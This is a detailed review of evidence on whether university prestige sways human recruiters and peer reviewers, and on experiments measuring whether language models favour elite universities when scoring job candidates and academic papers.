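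IT and accounting may be unusual because employers can judge the relevant skills fairly directly. Deming and colleagues found signs of the same thing in health jobs. Where a job required no certificate, employers called back 8.9 per cent of applicants with a certificate from a public college and 4.2 per cent of those with one from a for-profit college. Where the job required a certificate, and usually a licence or supervised practice as well, the rates were 5.8 and 4.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a licence gives employers direct evidence of competence, so the college's name adds less information, as the formula for statistical discrimination predicts. The jobs differed in other ways too, and Deming and colleagues call this explanation speculative. They also cite a study of Colombia by Bentley MacLeod and colleagues, in which the earnings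 advantage of attending a reputable college shrank after the country introduced national exams for graduating students.

Braun and colleagues found a related pattern for race and gender. In jobs where employers could screen applicants by checkable criteria, a sales internship, or programming and data skills together, narrowed the callback gap between white men and other applicants by about four percentage points. In jobs that depended more on subjective judgement, such as management, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. If university names work the same way, audits of routine entry-level jobs will tend to miss the names' largest effects.

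### School lists at elite firms

Audits also miss most recruitment at the firms that care most about prestige, because those firms do much of their hiring on campus. The sociologist Lauren Rivera studied such firms for *Pedigree* (2015), interviewing 120 people involved in hiring at leading American investment banks, law firms and consultancies, and spending nine months observing and helping with recruitment at one firm.

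These firms typically kept a short list of "core" universities and a longer list of "target" ones. At core universities they held receptions, sent alumni to meet students and set aside many interview places. They also interviewed at target universities, but put less money and effort into them. Students from anywhere else could apply through the firm's website, but often nobody read their applications unless someone inside the firm vouched for them. Most of the selection by university therefore happened before anyone compared résumés, and recruiters might never consider an outstanding applicant from an unlisted university such as Bridgewater State.

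Rivera asked recruiters what they inferred from a university's name. They valued the most famous universities because these were hard to get into, and they took admission as evidence of intelligence. They gave much less weight to how well the student had done there. Few thought that these universities taught more useful things, and some considered their courses too abstract for the job. This is close to Spence's account, in which employers can use a credential to sort people even if earning it taught them nothing. Some recruiters also took attendance at a less famous university as a sign of poor judgement or a lack of ambition, even though many students choose a university because it is cheap or close to home.

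The recruiters also had practical reasons for using a list of universities. They read applications between other tasks, often spending no more than a few minutes on each, and the list cut thousands of applicants to a manageable number. Famous names also reassured clients who were paying high fees for advice from 23-year-olds. A list can therefore be useful to a firm even if applicants from other universities would do the work equally well.

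Interviews reveal what recruiters believe and how the lists operate, but they can't measure how much a name adds to an applicant's chances. Rivera's subjects also came from unusually status-conscious firms that employ only a small share of graduates. Employers elsewhere say that the name matters little. In a 2013 Gallup survey for the Lumina Foundation, only 9 per cent of American business leaders said that where a candidate went to university was very important in hiring, while 84 per cent said the same of the candidate's knowledge of the field. In more recent surveys by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, employers also gave the university much less weight than relevant internships when choosing between otherwise equal candidates. Respondents may understate a preference that sounds snobbish, but their answers fit the audits of ordinary jobs quite well.

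In a 2025 experiment, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*) showed pairs of invented résumés to 1,725 people with hiring experience and asked whom they would interview. The researchers deliberately chose non-elite universities for the candidates with degrees, mostly mid-ranking public ones, because they expected famous names to have strong effects of their own. One comparison still came close to testing a famous name, because some candidates had a short online AI certificate from a university such as Oxford, while others only listed AI skills. Listing the skills raised the chance of an interview, and the certificate usually added little. It helped most for office assistants without a degree, who had no other university on their résumés.

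### Telling university from class

A firm that favours Harvard graduates may be responding to the social background it associates with them. Rivera found that elite firms selected candidates first by university and then by extracurricular activities, favouring expensive, time-consuming ones that were more common among the well-off.

Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, tested how gender and signs of social class affect hiring at large American law firms. They sent applications for summer jobs, which often lead to permanent ones, from students with the same academic record. Only the student's gender and signs of social class differed. A higher-class student listed sailing, polo and classical music, while a lower-class one listed athletics, country music and an award for students from low-income families. According to Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for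 Elite Jobs*, the researchers applied to 316 offices, and 16 per cent of the higher-class men received a callback, compared with 6 per cent of lower-class women, about 4 per cent of higher-class women and about 1 per cent of lower-class men.

The gap between the men is very large but is based on few cases. Each office received one application, so there were about 80 of each kind, and the 16 per cent was 13 callbacks. Rivera and Tilcsik therefore also surveyed 210 lawyers and interviewed 20 who hired for their firms. The lawyers thought that higher-class candidates of both sexes would fit in better with colleagues and clients, but doubted that higher-class women would stay committed to a demanding career.

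Class signals do not always have this effect. *Hidden (Dis)Advantages of Class*, a dissertation that combined an audit with a survey experiment, found that high-status tastes helped women who applied for customer-facing jobs but did not help men. The results are too inconsistent to assume that class accounts for a particular share of the response to an elite university.

Class can also matter when everyone has the same university on their résumé. *Making the Elite* (Shukla, 2022) followed graduates of one elite Indian college through every stage of hiring by private firms. Graduates from disadvantaged castes earned 11 per cent less than others with similar grades, test scores and experience. Almost nine-tenths of that gap arose between the final personal interviews and the job offers, and very little of it arose when employers read applications, set written tests or ran group debates. In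 the interviews, managers asked about family, neighbourhood and hobbies, which in this setting reveal caste almost perfectly. A correspondence audit would have missed almost all of the gap because it stops at the invitation to interview.

### Names on research papers

Journals and conferences differ in whether they let reviewers see an author's university. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names and universities from the reviewers.

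A notorious early experiment came close to a counterfactual swap. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American departments to the journals that had already published them, using invented names and institutions. Three journals noticed the resubmission, and eight of the other nine rejected the article, often citing serious flaws in its methods. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any of the articles under the original names for comparison. Since these journals rejected most submissions and reviewers often disagree, many of the articles might have been rejected even under the original names.

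Rebecca Blank ran a randomised experiment at the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, and published the results in 1991. For two years the journal hid the author's identity on every other paper it sent to referees. Referees were more critical of these papers, and the journal accepted around 11 per cent of them, compared with around 15 per cent of the papers that showed the author's identity.

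Blank's abstract reports that double-blind review made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities or to those at colleges and low-ranked universities. Authors at universities just below the top and at institutions outside academia, such as government agencies, did worse under it. Later papers nevertheless often cite Blank as evidence that single-blind review favours authors from top universities. Perhaps authors at top universities wrote papers strong enough to succeed either way, while a good affiliation helped referees to give borderline papers the benefit of the doubt. Or hiding names may have failed to conceal the most famous authors, since referees in the double-blind group correctly identified the author nearly half the time. Neither explanation supports the simple claim that referees favour the highest-ranked universities.

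Medical conferences provide more direct evidence on institutional prestige. The American Heart Association began hiding authors' identities from reviewers in 2002. In a 2006 study, Joseph Ross and colleagues compared acceptance rates before and after the change. Among American submissions, the rate fell from 51 to 39 per cent for highly prestigious institutions and from 33 to 29 per cent for less prestigious ones, narrowing the gap from 18 to 10 percentage points. The association did not assign papers to the two systems at random, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed. The remaining gap could reflect better research or reviewers' guesses about who had written it.

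Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin used random assignment at a 2017 computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and affiliations and two who did not. After allowing for the scores from the reviewers who did not see this information, the odds of a positive verdict from those who did were 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university. That would raise a 20 per cent chance of a positive verdict to about 28 per cent. The odds were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author and 2.10 times as high for those from a leading company.

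Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later showed that this kind of analysis can detect bias where there is none. Two anonymous reviews are a noisy measure of a paper's quality. If papers from top universities are better on average, the affiliation will predict some of the quality that the anonymous scores missed. It will then seem to influence the reviewers who saw it, even if they judged only the text. The conference result is therefore good evidence that affiliation was associated with more favourable reviews, but weaker evidence of how much of the difference it caused.

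In 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues had more than 500 people review the same paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. They varied which author's name, if any, the reviewers saw. Among reviewers who had agreed to take part before seeing a name, 65 per cent recommended rejection when the paper carried only Inoua's name, 48 per cent when it was anonymous and 23 per cent when it carried only Smith's.

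The paper's quality cannot explain this very large effect, and neither can the university's name, because Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University in California. The experiment measured the effect of personal fame, and a Nobel prize is a much stronger signal than a job at a well-known university. Huber and colleagues used only one paper, and the gap might have been much smaller with a clearly excellent or clearly poor one.

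### Why a callback rate is not a score

A callback rate depends on how many applicants the employer wants as well as on how the employer judges them, so comparing these results with a language model's scores does not by itself show whether the model is more or less biased than people.

Take Gaddis's result for white candidates, 17.5 per cent for elite universities and 11.4 per cent for the others. Suppose employers form an overall impression of each applicant, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that everyone above some bar gets a callback. The elite name then has to raise the average impression by about 0.27 standard deviations to produce the observed gap. The same increase has very different effects at other bars:

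| Callback rate without the elite name | Callback rate with it | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 100% |
| 11.4% | 17.5% | 54% |
| 50% | 61% | 21% |

The same preference can therefore double an applicant's chances at a very selective employer and raise them by a fifth at one that interviews half of its applicants. Comparing a model with these employers requires knowing how widely its scores vary across real applicants. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache measured a gap of 0.185 points out of ten. This would match the preference of Gaddis's employers if the model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the standard deviation were 2, the model's preference would be about a third as strong.

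Callbacks also reflect things other than judgement. Some employers fill the job before the application arrives or never open the application, which lowers the callback rate for both universities and shrinks the difference between them. An audit can therefore understate the preference of the recruiters who read the résumé, whereas a model scores everything it receives. An audit also averages over hundreds or thousands of employers, some of whom may care a great deal about prestige while most do not, but an experiment on one model with one set of instructions measures a single evaluator.

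Recommendations from peer reviewers are closer to what a model produces, but reviewers differ in how harsh they are, and an editor may overrule them. To compare people and models directly, researchers would have to give both the same documents, swap the university names in the same way, and ask the same question.

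## Experiments in which language models score job candidates

Most hiring experiments on language models vary the applicant's name to study race and gender, and don't vary the university. The few that vary education are the main evidence on whether a famous university helps a job candidate. One of them isolates the effect of university names fairly well and finds score gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 points out of ten. The others change several things at once, test something close to prestige rather than prestige itself, or report results in a way that doesn't show which universities did better.

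### An education effect in 40 per cent of occupations

Iso and colleagues ran the largest experiment to vary university names. The published results support a much weaker conclusion than the one other researchers cite them for, which is that models still favour elite universities in hiring after their biases about race and gender have faded.

Iso and colleagues took 400 real pairs of a job description and a résumé, ten from each of 40 occupations. The applicant suited the job in half of the pairs. They made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and college, and asked twelve models, ranging from the first version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to score every version from 1 to 10. This gave 384,000 scores. The colleges included four from the Ivy League (Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Columbia), four lesser-known ones (Central Arkansas, Western Carolina, Eastern Michigan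 and Southern Illinois), four historically Black colleges, such as Howard, and four women's colleges, such as Wellesley.

For each model and occupation, the researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how many points each trait adds to or subtracts from the score. The regression set very small effects to exactly zero, and the researchers treated any trait with a remaining effect as an influence on the score. Education influenced the score in 8 of the 40 occupations (20 per cent) with Llama 3 and in 16 (40 per cent) with Llama 3.1. This rise is the paper's most striking result, but the count ignores the size and direction of the effects. An occupation in which Howard graduates gain 0.02 points would count the same as one in which Harvard graduates gain a whole point.

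Iso and colleagues published the effects themselves for two comparisons: the Ivy League against historically Black colleges, and the Ivy League against women's colleges. They averaged them over three groups of occupations, so there are 36 figures for each comparison, three for each model. They divide like this:

| Compared with the Ivy League | Favour the other colleges | Zero | Favour the Ivy League |
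|---|---|---|---|
| Historically Black colleges | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Women's colleges | 10 | 7 | 19 |

The largest effects came from the models that were worst at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. Llama 1 favoured historically Black colleges by 0.46 points in one group of occupations, and Yi-34B favoured the Ivy League by 0.28. Neither model was much better than chance at identifying suitable applicants, so employers would have had little reason to use them. Llama 3.1, the model with the surprising rise, favoured historically Black colleges by 0.02 and 0.03 points in two groups of occupations and showed no effect in the third. It favoured the Ivy League over women's colleges by at most 0.03 points. For GPT-4o, five of the six figures were zero, and the sixth showed a 0.01-point preference for women's colleges.

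These figures omit the comparison between Harvard and Eastern Michigan, which would test prestige most directly. Howard's name is also a proxy for race, and Wellesley is nearly as prestigious as Harvard. Most of the education effects in the 40 per cent may have come from the lesser-known colleges, and graduates of those colleges may have fared worse, but the paper doesn't establish either.

Another problem is that the prompt told the models to consider "educational background" along with work experience and technical skills. An employer might mean the degree and the subject by that, but a model that gave Harvard a little extra credit was arguably following the instruction. Given these problems, the experiment is good evidence that college names can change scores slightly, but weak evidence that elite names get higher scores.

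### MIT and three other universities

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache ran three experiments and reported the direction and size of the effects. They used four small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The models scored candidates from 0 to 10 in thirty scenarios. Six scenarios were about hiring a research scientist, and the rest were about scholarships, business loans, research grants and development projects. Each experiment produced 1,440 scores, and the results below pool all five fields unless stated otherwise.

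In the first experiment, candidates from MIT averaged 7.76 and otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador averaged 7.46, a gap of 0.297 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.175 to 0.422). The gap appeared in all four models, ranging from 0.22 in GPT-4o-mini to 0.37 in Gemini. Changing the candidate's name from John Smith to Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan made no detectable difference.

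Two universities in the middle, the University of Chile and the National University of Colombia, averaged 7.57 and 7.58, although the researchers had placed Chile in a higher ranking band. So most of the drop came between MIT and the next university, and scores did not decline steadily down the ranking. Human employers showed a similar pattern in the audits, where a Stanford degree helped applicants but one from a somewhat better public university often did not.

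MIT was also the only American university in that experiment, so the models might have been rewarding the country. The second experiment, which produced the average prestige effect of 0.185 points, was designed to separate the two, and it also found an average country effect of 0.126. The four means behind those averages look rather different:

| | More prestigious | Less prestigious | Prestige gap |
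|---|---|---|---|
| United States | MIT, 7.76 | Framingham State, 7.47 | 0.29 |
| Latin America | UNAM, 7.53 | Guayaquil, 7.45 | 0.08 |
| Country gap | 0.23 | 0.02 | |

Three of the universities are within 0.08 points of one another, and MIT is well above them. A preference for MIT alone would explain the data about as well as a preference for prestige and, to a lesser extent, for rich countries. The country effect may also partly reflect prestige, because MIT ranks well above UNAM in world rankings.

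UNAM, in Mexico, is more prestigious than Framingham State, in the United States, so comparing them could have shown whether models respond to prestige or to country. UNAM led by 0.058 points, with an interval from −0.072 to 0.186. Almost all of this lead came from Claude Haiku, which put UNAM 0.22 points ahead, while the other three models scored the two universities within 0.05 points of each other. The interval makes a strong preference for American universities regardless of prestige unlikely, but it does not show whether UNAM's prestige helped.

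In the hiring scenarios alone the order reversed, with a country effect of 0.187 and a prestige effect of 0.160. The intervals overlap almost completely, so six scenarios are too few to tell which mattered more to these models. The largest prestige effect, 0.278, was in business loans, where a university's name is least relevant. For scholarships and research grants the effect was not distinguishable from zero. These differences between fields are also well within the margin of error.

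The confidence intervals describe how much the results might change with other scenarios, but not with other universities. The choice of universities is probably the greater source of uncertainty when one name accounts for most of the effect. The scenarios also gave each university's city, so a model could have responded to the city name "Cambridge" as well as to "MIT".

### What 0.3 points can do at a cut-off

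A gap of 0.3 points out of ten sounds negligible, but it can matter to applicants near the cut-off.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 applicants, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1 point. That standard deviation is an assumption. The employer interviews everyone who scores above 8.5. The share who pass is

pass rate = 1 − Φ((cut-off − average − lift) / standard deviation)

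where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, and the lift is whatever the university's name adds. Without any lift, the expression in brackets is (8.5 − 7.5)/1 = 1, and 16 per cent of applicants pass, or about 159 people. If every applicant's university added 0.3 points, the expression would fall to 0.7, and 24 per cent would pass, or about 242 people. An individual applicant's chance of an interview has risen by half.

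With the same cut-off and spread, the gaps from the second experiment would have these effects:

| Change of university | Lift in points | Share passing, up from 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham State to UNAM | 0.058 | 17% |
| Less to more prestigious, hiring scenarios only | 0.160 | 20% |
| Framingham State to MIT | 0.291 | 24% |

The effect on the pass rate depends heavily on how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation were 2 points and the cut-off still let 16 per cent through, a lift of 0.3 points would raise the pass rate only to 20 per cent. With a standard deviation of half a point, the rate would reach 34 per cent. In the first experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, the scores that one model gave to candidates with the same name and university had standard deviations of between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Those candidates all had the same credentials, but real applicants differ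 far more, which should widen the spread of scores and weaken the effect of the university's name.

Models also tend to give round numbers, so their scores bunch together and a bell curve describes them poorly. If a model gives every candidate either 7 or 8, and the averages are 7.4 for MIT and 7.1 for Guayaquil, the gap is still 0.3 points. An employer that interviews only candidates who score 8 would then interview 40 per cent of the MIT candidates and 10 per cent of the Guayaquil candidates. With a cut-off of 7, it would interview everyone. To find out how a prestige gap affects who gets an interview, an employer has to look at the scores just below its own cut-off.

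### A paper in *Nature*

The third experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache added a much stronger signal, the journal in which the candidate had published. The candidate came from MIT or Guayaquil, and the journal was either *Nature*, perhaps the world's most famous scientific journal, or the little-known *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*.

| | *Nature* | Little-known journal | Journal gap |
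|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 | 1.75 |
| Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| University gap | 0.15 | 0.53 | |

The journal effect averaged 1.937 points and the university effect 0.341. Under the assumptions of the cut-off example, an increase of 1.937 points would raise the pass rate from 16 to 83 per cent. The journal effect was clear in every model, though it ranged from 0.88 points in Llama to 2.94 in Claude Haiku. The university effect was clear only in Gemini and Llama.

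The journal's name is also a kind of prestige, but it carries information that a university's name doesn't. Editors and expert referees at *Nature* read this candidate's paper and chose it over most of the others they received. A university's name reflects a decision that admissions staff made about a teenager, perhaps ten years earlier, and it is the same for the strongest and weakest graduates. For a job as a research scientist, a *Nature* paper is close to a sample of the work, so an employer may want the journal to have a large effect.

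This defence has limits. The average includes the loan scenarios, and a *Nature* paper is no guide to whether someone will repay a business loan. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache point out that language, publication costs and a lack of contacts among reviewers keep many researchers in poorer countries out of famous journals. A model that relies on journals may therefore restore part of the advantage that an employer hoped to remove by ignoring universities.

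The score gap between MIT and Guayaquil fell from 0.53 points to 0.15 when the candidate had a *Nature* paper. The formula for statistical discrimination predicts this, since the university's name adds less information when there is better evidence about the person. The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, which is that these models rarely give scores much above 8 in such scenarios, so the MIT candidate's score had little room to rise.

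The contrast between the journals was also extreme, and the weaker one was an odd choice. Leyva-Vázquez edits that journal, as the paper discloses, and the journal's title refers to a system of logic that Smarandache devised. Models may have given lower scores because of the unusual subject as well as the journal's low standing. Comparing two ordinary journals of different rank would be a better test.

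Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also claim that models score candidates from less-known universities less consistently, which would be a separate disadvantage. Their figures support this for Claude Haiku and Llama, but GPT-4o-mini was equally consistent for MIT and Guayaquil, and Gemini was slightly more consistent for Guayaquil.

### How often a decision changes

Basu and Chakraborty asked models for decisions rather than scores, which leave the employer to set a cut-off. Authority swaps changed 10.9 per cent of hiring decisions, compared with 5.8 per cent of decisions across all ten fields. But each of the eleven models judged only ten hiring vignettes with authority swaps, so the hiring figure represents about 12 changed decisions out of 110, with a confidence interval of 6.4 to 18.1 per cent. Hiring had the second-highest rate of the ten fields, after finance at 22.6 per cent, and university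 admission was near the bottom at 0.9 per cent.

The 5 per cent baseline for harmless edits is uncertain. Swapping applicants' names to suggest a different race or gender flipped only 2.2 per cent of decisions. A bigger edit should not cause fewer flips than a trivial one, so 5 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the noise in these vignettes. If so, the authority effect in hiring exceeds the noise by more than it seems to. But Basu and Chakraborty give a single noise level for all ten fields, and only 30 of their harmless edits concerned hiring.

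It is unclear how many of the 12 flips involved a university, because the authority category is broad and the paper's appendix includes no hiring vignette. The appendix does include a finance vignette, in which the same recommendation for the same company comes from either JP Morgan's top-rated analyst or a retail investor's blog. Many people would think it reasonable to trust those two sources differently, and the same may be true of some of the hiring swaps.

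The differences between models are perhaps the most useful result for an employer. Across all ten fields, authority swaps flipped 1 per cent of decisions by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 2 per cent by Claude Opus 4.6, 6 per cent by GPT-5.2 and 10 per cent by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure comes from about 100 cases, so the true rate could plausibly range from 6 to 17 per cent for Sonnet and from 1 to 7 per cent for Opus. The samples are too small to rank the two middle models reliably. But the two Claude models seem to differ severalfold, so a test of one model is a poor guide to another from the same company.

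### When the candidate has a track record

Hoffmann and colleagues, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, varied the level of the degree instead of the university. They combined 10,800 invented profiles of French software developers with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the marketplace already used, estimated each candidate's chance of being hired on a ten-point scale. It scored all 172,800 pairs three times. Since every characteristic varied independently of the others, the researchers could measure what each one was worth:

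| Weakness in the profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience when the project asks for five | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Previous job at a small company instead of a large one | −0.04 |

The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so having the lower degree reduced a candidate's score by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The reduction was slightly larger, about 0.10 points, for a candidate who matched the project perfectly in every other respect. The last row comes closest to testing institutional prestige. The large companies included well-known ones such as the insurer AXA, but they made almost no difference to the score.

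These candidates' profiles listed skills, years of experience and client ratings, so Gemini may give more weight to education when scoring a new graduate. The result still shows that a model can give education very little weight when better evidence is available.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried a small variation in which Gemini ranked three candidates at a time. Education, previous employer and the applicant's name all had more influence than in the scoring task, while experience and reputation had less. The researchers call the finding preliminary, but scoring candidates one by one may understate how much education, employer and name matter when a model has to choose between candidates.

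### Choosing between two candidates

Gender is a clearer example of how a preference that barely affects scores can become visible when a model chooses between two close candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and repeated each test. The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of about 30,700 decisions. When they rated the same CVs one at a time, women scored higher by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a reliable difference. If university names have a similar effect, a gap of 0.06 points could still decide who gets the last interview place.

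However, side-by-side tests have a serious flaw, because the order of the CVs can affect the result. The models in Rozado's experiment picked the first CV 63.5 per cent of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a reliable preference for the first candidate. Position therefore mattered more than gender. In a test that always listed the Harvard graduate first, a model that ignored universities could appear to prefer Harvard by 63.5 to 36.5 per cent.

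The four newer models that Roy and colleagues tested instead favoured candidates listed later, strongly enough to override differences in qualifications. With Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the better résumé won less than half the time when it came first. When the models chose from four candidates, presented in all 24 possible orders, the best candidate was most likely to win when listed last. An employer therefore can't correct for position by assuming that the first candidate has an advantage.

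Running every pair in both orders removes most of the distortion caused by the candidates' positions. Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs of identical candidates from Harvard and Bridgewater State. In 27 pairs the model chooses whoever comes first, in 40 it chooses Harvard both times, and in 33 it chooses Bridgewater State both times. The first candidate then wins 63.5 per cent of the 200 decisions, the same share as in Rozado's experiment, and Harvard wins 53.5 per cent. In the 73 pairs where the model chooses the same candidate both times, Harvard wins 55 per cent. The researcher should also report the other 27 pairs, because their outcomes depended on the order of the files.

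Neither Rozado nor Roy and colleagues varied the university, so how much it counts in a direct choice remains a guess.

### What tests of newer models cover

Models' preferences can change considerably between generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on yes-or-no interview decisions for 24,024 matched pairs of candidates, one with a typically white name and the other with a typically Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model tested either treated the two groups alike or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The experiments on university prestige mostly used models that their developers have since replaced, so the results may not hold for the models employers use now.

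The large audits of 2026 do little to fill the gap. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in a pair the same school, degree and grades. Schools differed between applications for different jobs, so the data might reveal a preference for some schools, but the researchers compared candidates only within pairs. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying signs of gender and ethnicity but keeping the education section identical. Almost all the résumés had "Company Name" in place of real employers, so that famous firms couldn't influence the models either. The versions meant to suggest a white applicant mentioned a university alumni network, but only as one of several cues that changed together.

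One experiment from September 2026 did vary the standing of candidates' universities, along with many other details. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set up committees of AI agents to judge candidates for jobs such as Java developer and HR manager. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Qwen 3.5 Flash. Three agents, playing a technical lead, a fellow developer and a recruiter, screened each CV, and three more, playing executives, made the final decision. The researchers recorded what the agents wrote at each stage.

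Final hiring rates were fairly balanced, but the agents treated candidates less evenly before the decision. In some versions of the committee, details such as the candidate's university, city and hobbies affected judgements of ability or fit. Zhao and colleagues calculate that differences in the process were between 2.7 and 4.7 times as strong as differences in outcomes. That ratio is hard to interpret because it puts suspicious wording and hiring rates on the same scale. The main results also group universities with cities and hobbies, so they don't give a separate estimate for the university. They do suggest that a test of final decisions alone could miss part of the university's effect. For example, the committee might hire a graduate of an obscure university after asking for more checks on them than on anyone else.

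The experiment with the most recent models is *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), which tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, on upper-class Chilean surnames. When the models had to guess what kind of school and university a person attended, they gave prestigious ones a higher probability for upper-class surnames than for common ones. The difference ranged from 6 percentage points in GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 in Gemini.

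The same models then judged matched candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. For five of the eight models, Abdullah X could rule out the surname changing the average score by as much as a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimates for the other three were less precise, and the largest of them, for Llama 4 Maverick, was just under that size. Models with stronger associations did not show reliably larger effects on decisions, although eight models are too few to say much about that. The main test gave the models explicit weights for each piece of evidence, which left less room for the surname to matter. But when Abdullah X removed the weights, the models showed no reliable preference for elite surnames.

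Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association of all, yet its decisions hardly changed. This doesn't show that the model would ignore a university. A surname is no evidence of ability, and developers have had years of warnings about models that judge people by their names. But a university normally appears on a résumé and employers often ask about it, so a model could disregard the surname and still give the Harvard graduate a higher score.

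## Experiments in which language models review academic papers

A score that changes with the author's affiliation alone is harder to justify in peer review than in hiring, because a reviewer has the whole paper rather than a summary like a résumé. Most experiments that vary the affiliation have found that models score papers slightly higher when it is prestigious. There is less evidence that this changes decisions, and one often-cited claim about rejections has weakened since it was first published.

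Records of real reviews can't separate the effect of prestige from the quality of the papers. *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias* analysed reviews from a publisher and from computer science conferences. Characteristics of authors' institutions had moderate to large effects on the outcome, but the method could not show whether some institutions simply produced better papers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, express the problem as a formula, which in simplified form is

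expected rating = average quality of papers by authors of this standing + γ × standing visible to the reviewer

Here γ (gamma) is the number of points that visible standing adds by itself. An experiment that holds the text constant also holds the paper's quality constant, so any difference in points between affiliations comes from the second term.

### Ten papers and four universities

Howell and colleagues took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*: four in the physical sciences, three in the biological sciences and three in the social sciences. They combined each paper with 40 invented authors and four universities (Harvard, Stanford and two regional ones). GPT-4o-mini answered five separate requests about each combination, 50 times each. As an editor, it gave a quality score from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject the paper without review (desk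 rejection). As a specialist reviewer, it gave a score, comments and a recommendation. The researchers also ran each request 500 times with anonymous papers for comparison, which brought the total to 402,500 responses.

At first the model could identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

| Response | Harvard and Stanford | Regional universities |
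|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Reviewer's score | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Desk rejection | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 6.4% | 6.9% |

The regional universities lowered the editor's score by 1.0 per cent and the reviewer's by 0.6 per cent, both less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They raised the rate of rejection recommendations by half a percentage point, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

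These results may look general because there are so many responses, but they all come from the same ten papers. They show precisely how GPT-4o-mini treats those papers, not how it would treat others. The effect on rejection was 1.6 percentage points in the biological sciences and close to zero elsewhere. Three of the ten papers were in biology, and a 1.6-point effect on those alone gives an overall effect of about 0.5 points, so nearly all of the effect came from those three papers, and possibly from only one of them. Desk rejections also occurred only in biology and made up almost exactly a tenth of all decisions, so the model probably desk-rejected one particular paper nearly every time, whatever the university.

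Howell and colleagues also ran many tests for different fields and groups of authors, and some would look significant by chance. If nothing had any effect, 65 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 96 per cent of the time. The researchers corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After correction, the reduction in the editor's scores remained significant in all three fields, but the reduction in the reviewer's scores remained significant only in the physical sciences. The biology result for rejection was not significant even before correction (p = 0.062). Applying Holm's method to just the five responses would raise the p-value for the overall effect on rejection from 0.045 to about 0.135.

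One effect on rejection remained significant after correction, and it depends on the author's gender. At Harvard and Stanford, the model recommended rejecting women's papers 1.0 percentage point less often than men's. At the regional universities, it recommended rejecting them 0.6 points more often. Neither gap is reliable by itself, but the 1.6-point difference between them is (corrected p = 0.013). Reviewers' quality scores followed the same pattern. Averaged over all four universities, gender made almost no difference to rejection, so the effect is visible only when the two groups of universities are analysed separately.

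In the first version of their paper (September 2025), Howell and colleagues wrote that papers from low-prestige institutions faced "a significantly higher risk of rejection", and they called affiliation a "decisive status cue". In the August 2026 revision, they kept the estimate of half a percentage point but described it as statistically marginal, and they treated the lower quality scores as the robust finding. They also reduced their estimate of the editor's penalty from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent. The earlier claim still circulates. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, for example, cite the study as evidence that lower-prestige affiliations raise the risk of rejection.

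Both versions also report that naming any author cut rejection recommendations by about a quarter compared with anonymous papers. The raw rates were 6.7 per cent with a name and 8.2 per cent without. Only 500 runs were anonymous, and the difference between the raw rates could be due to chance (p = 0.22 in a simple comparison). If the difference is real, even authors at the regional universities did better than anonymous ones.

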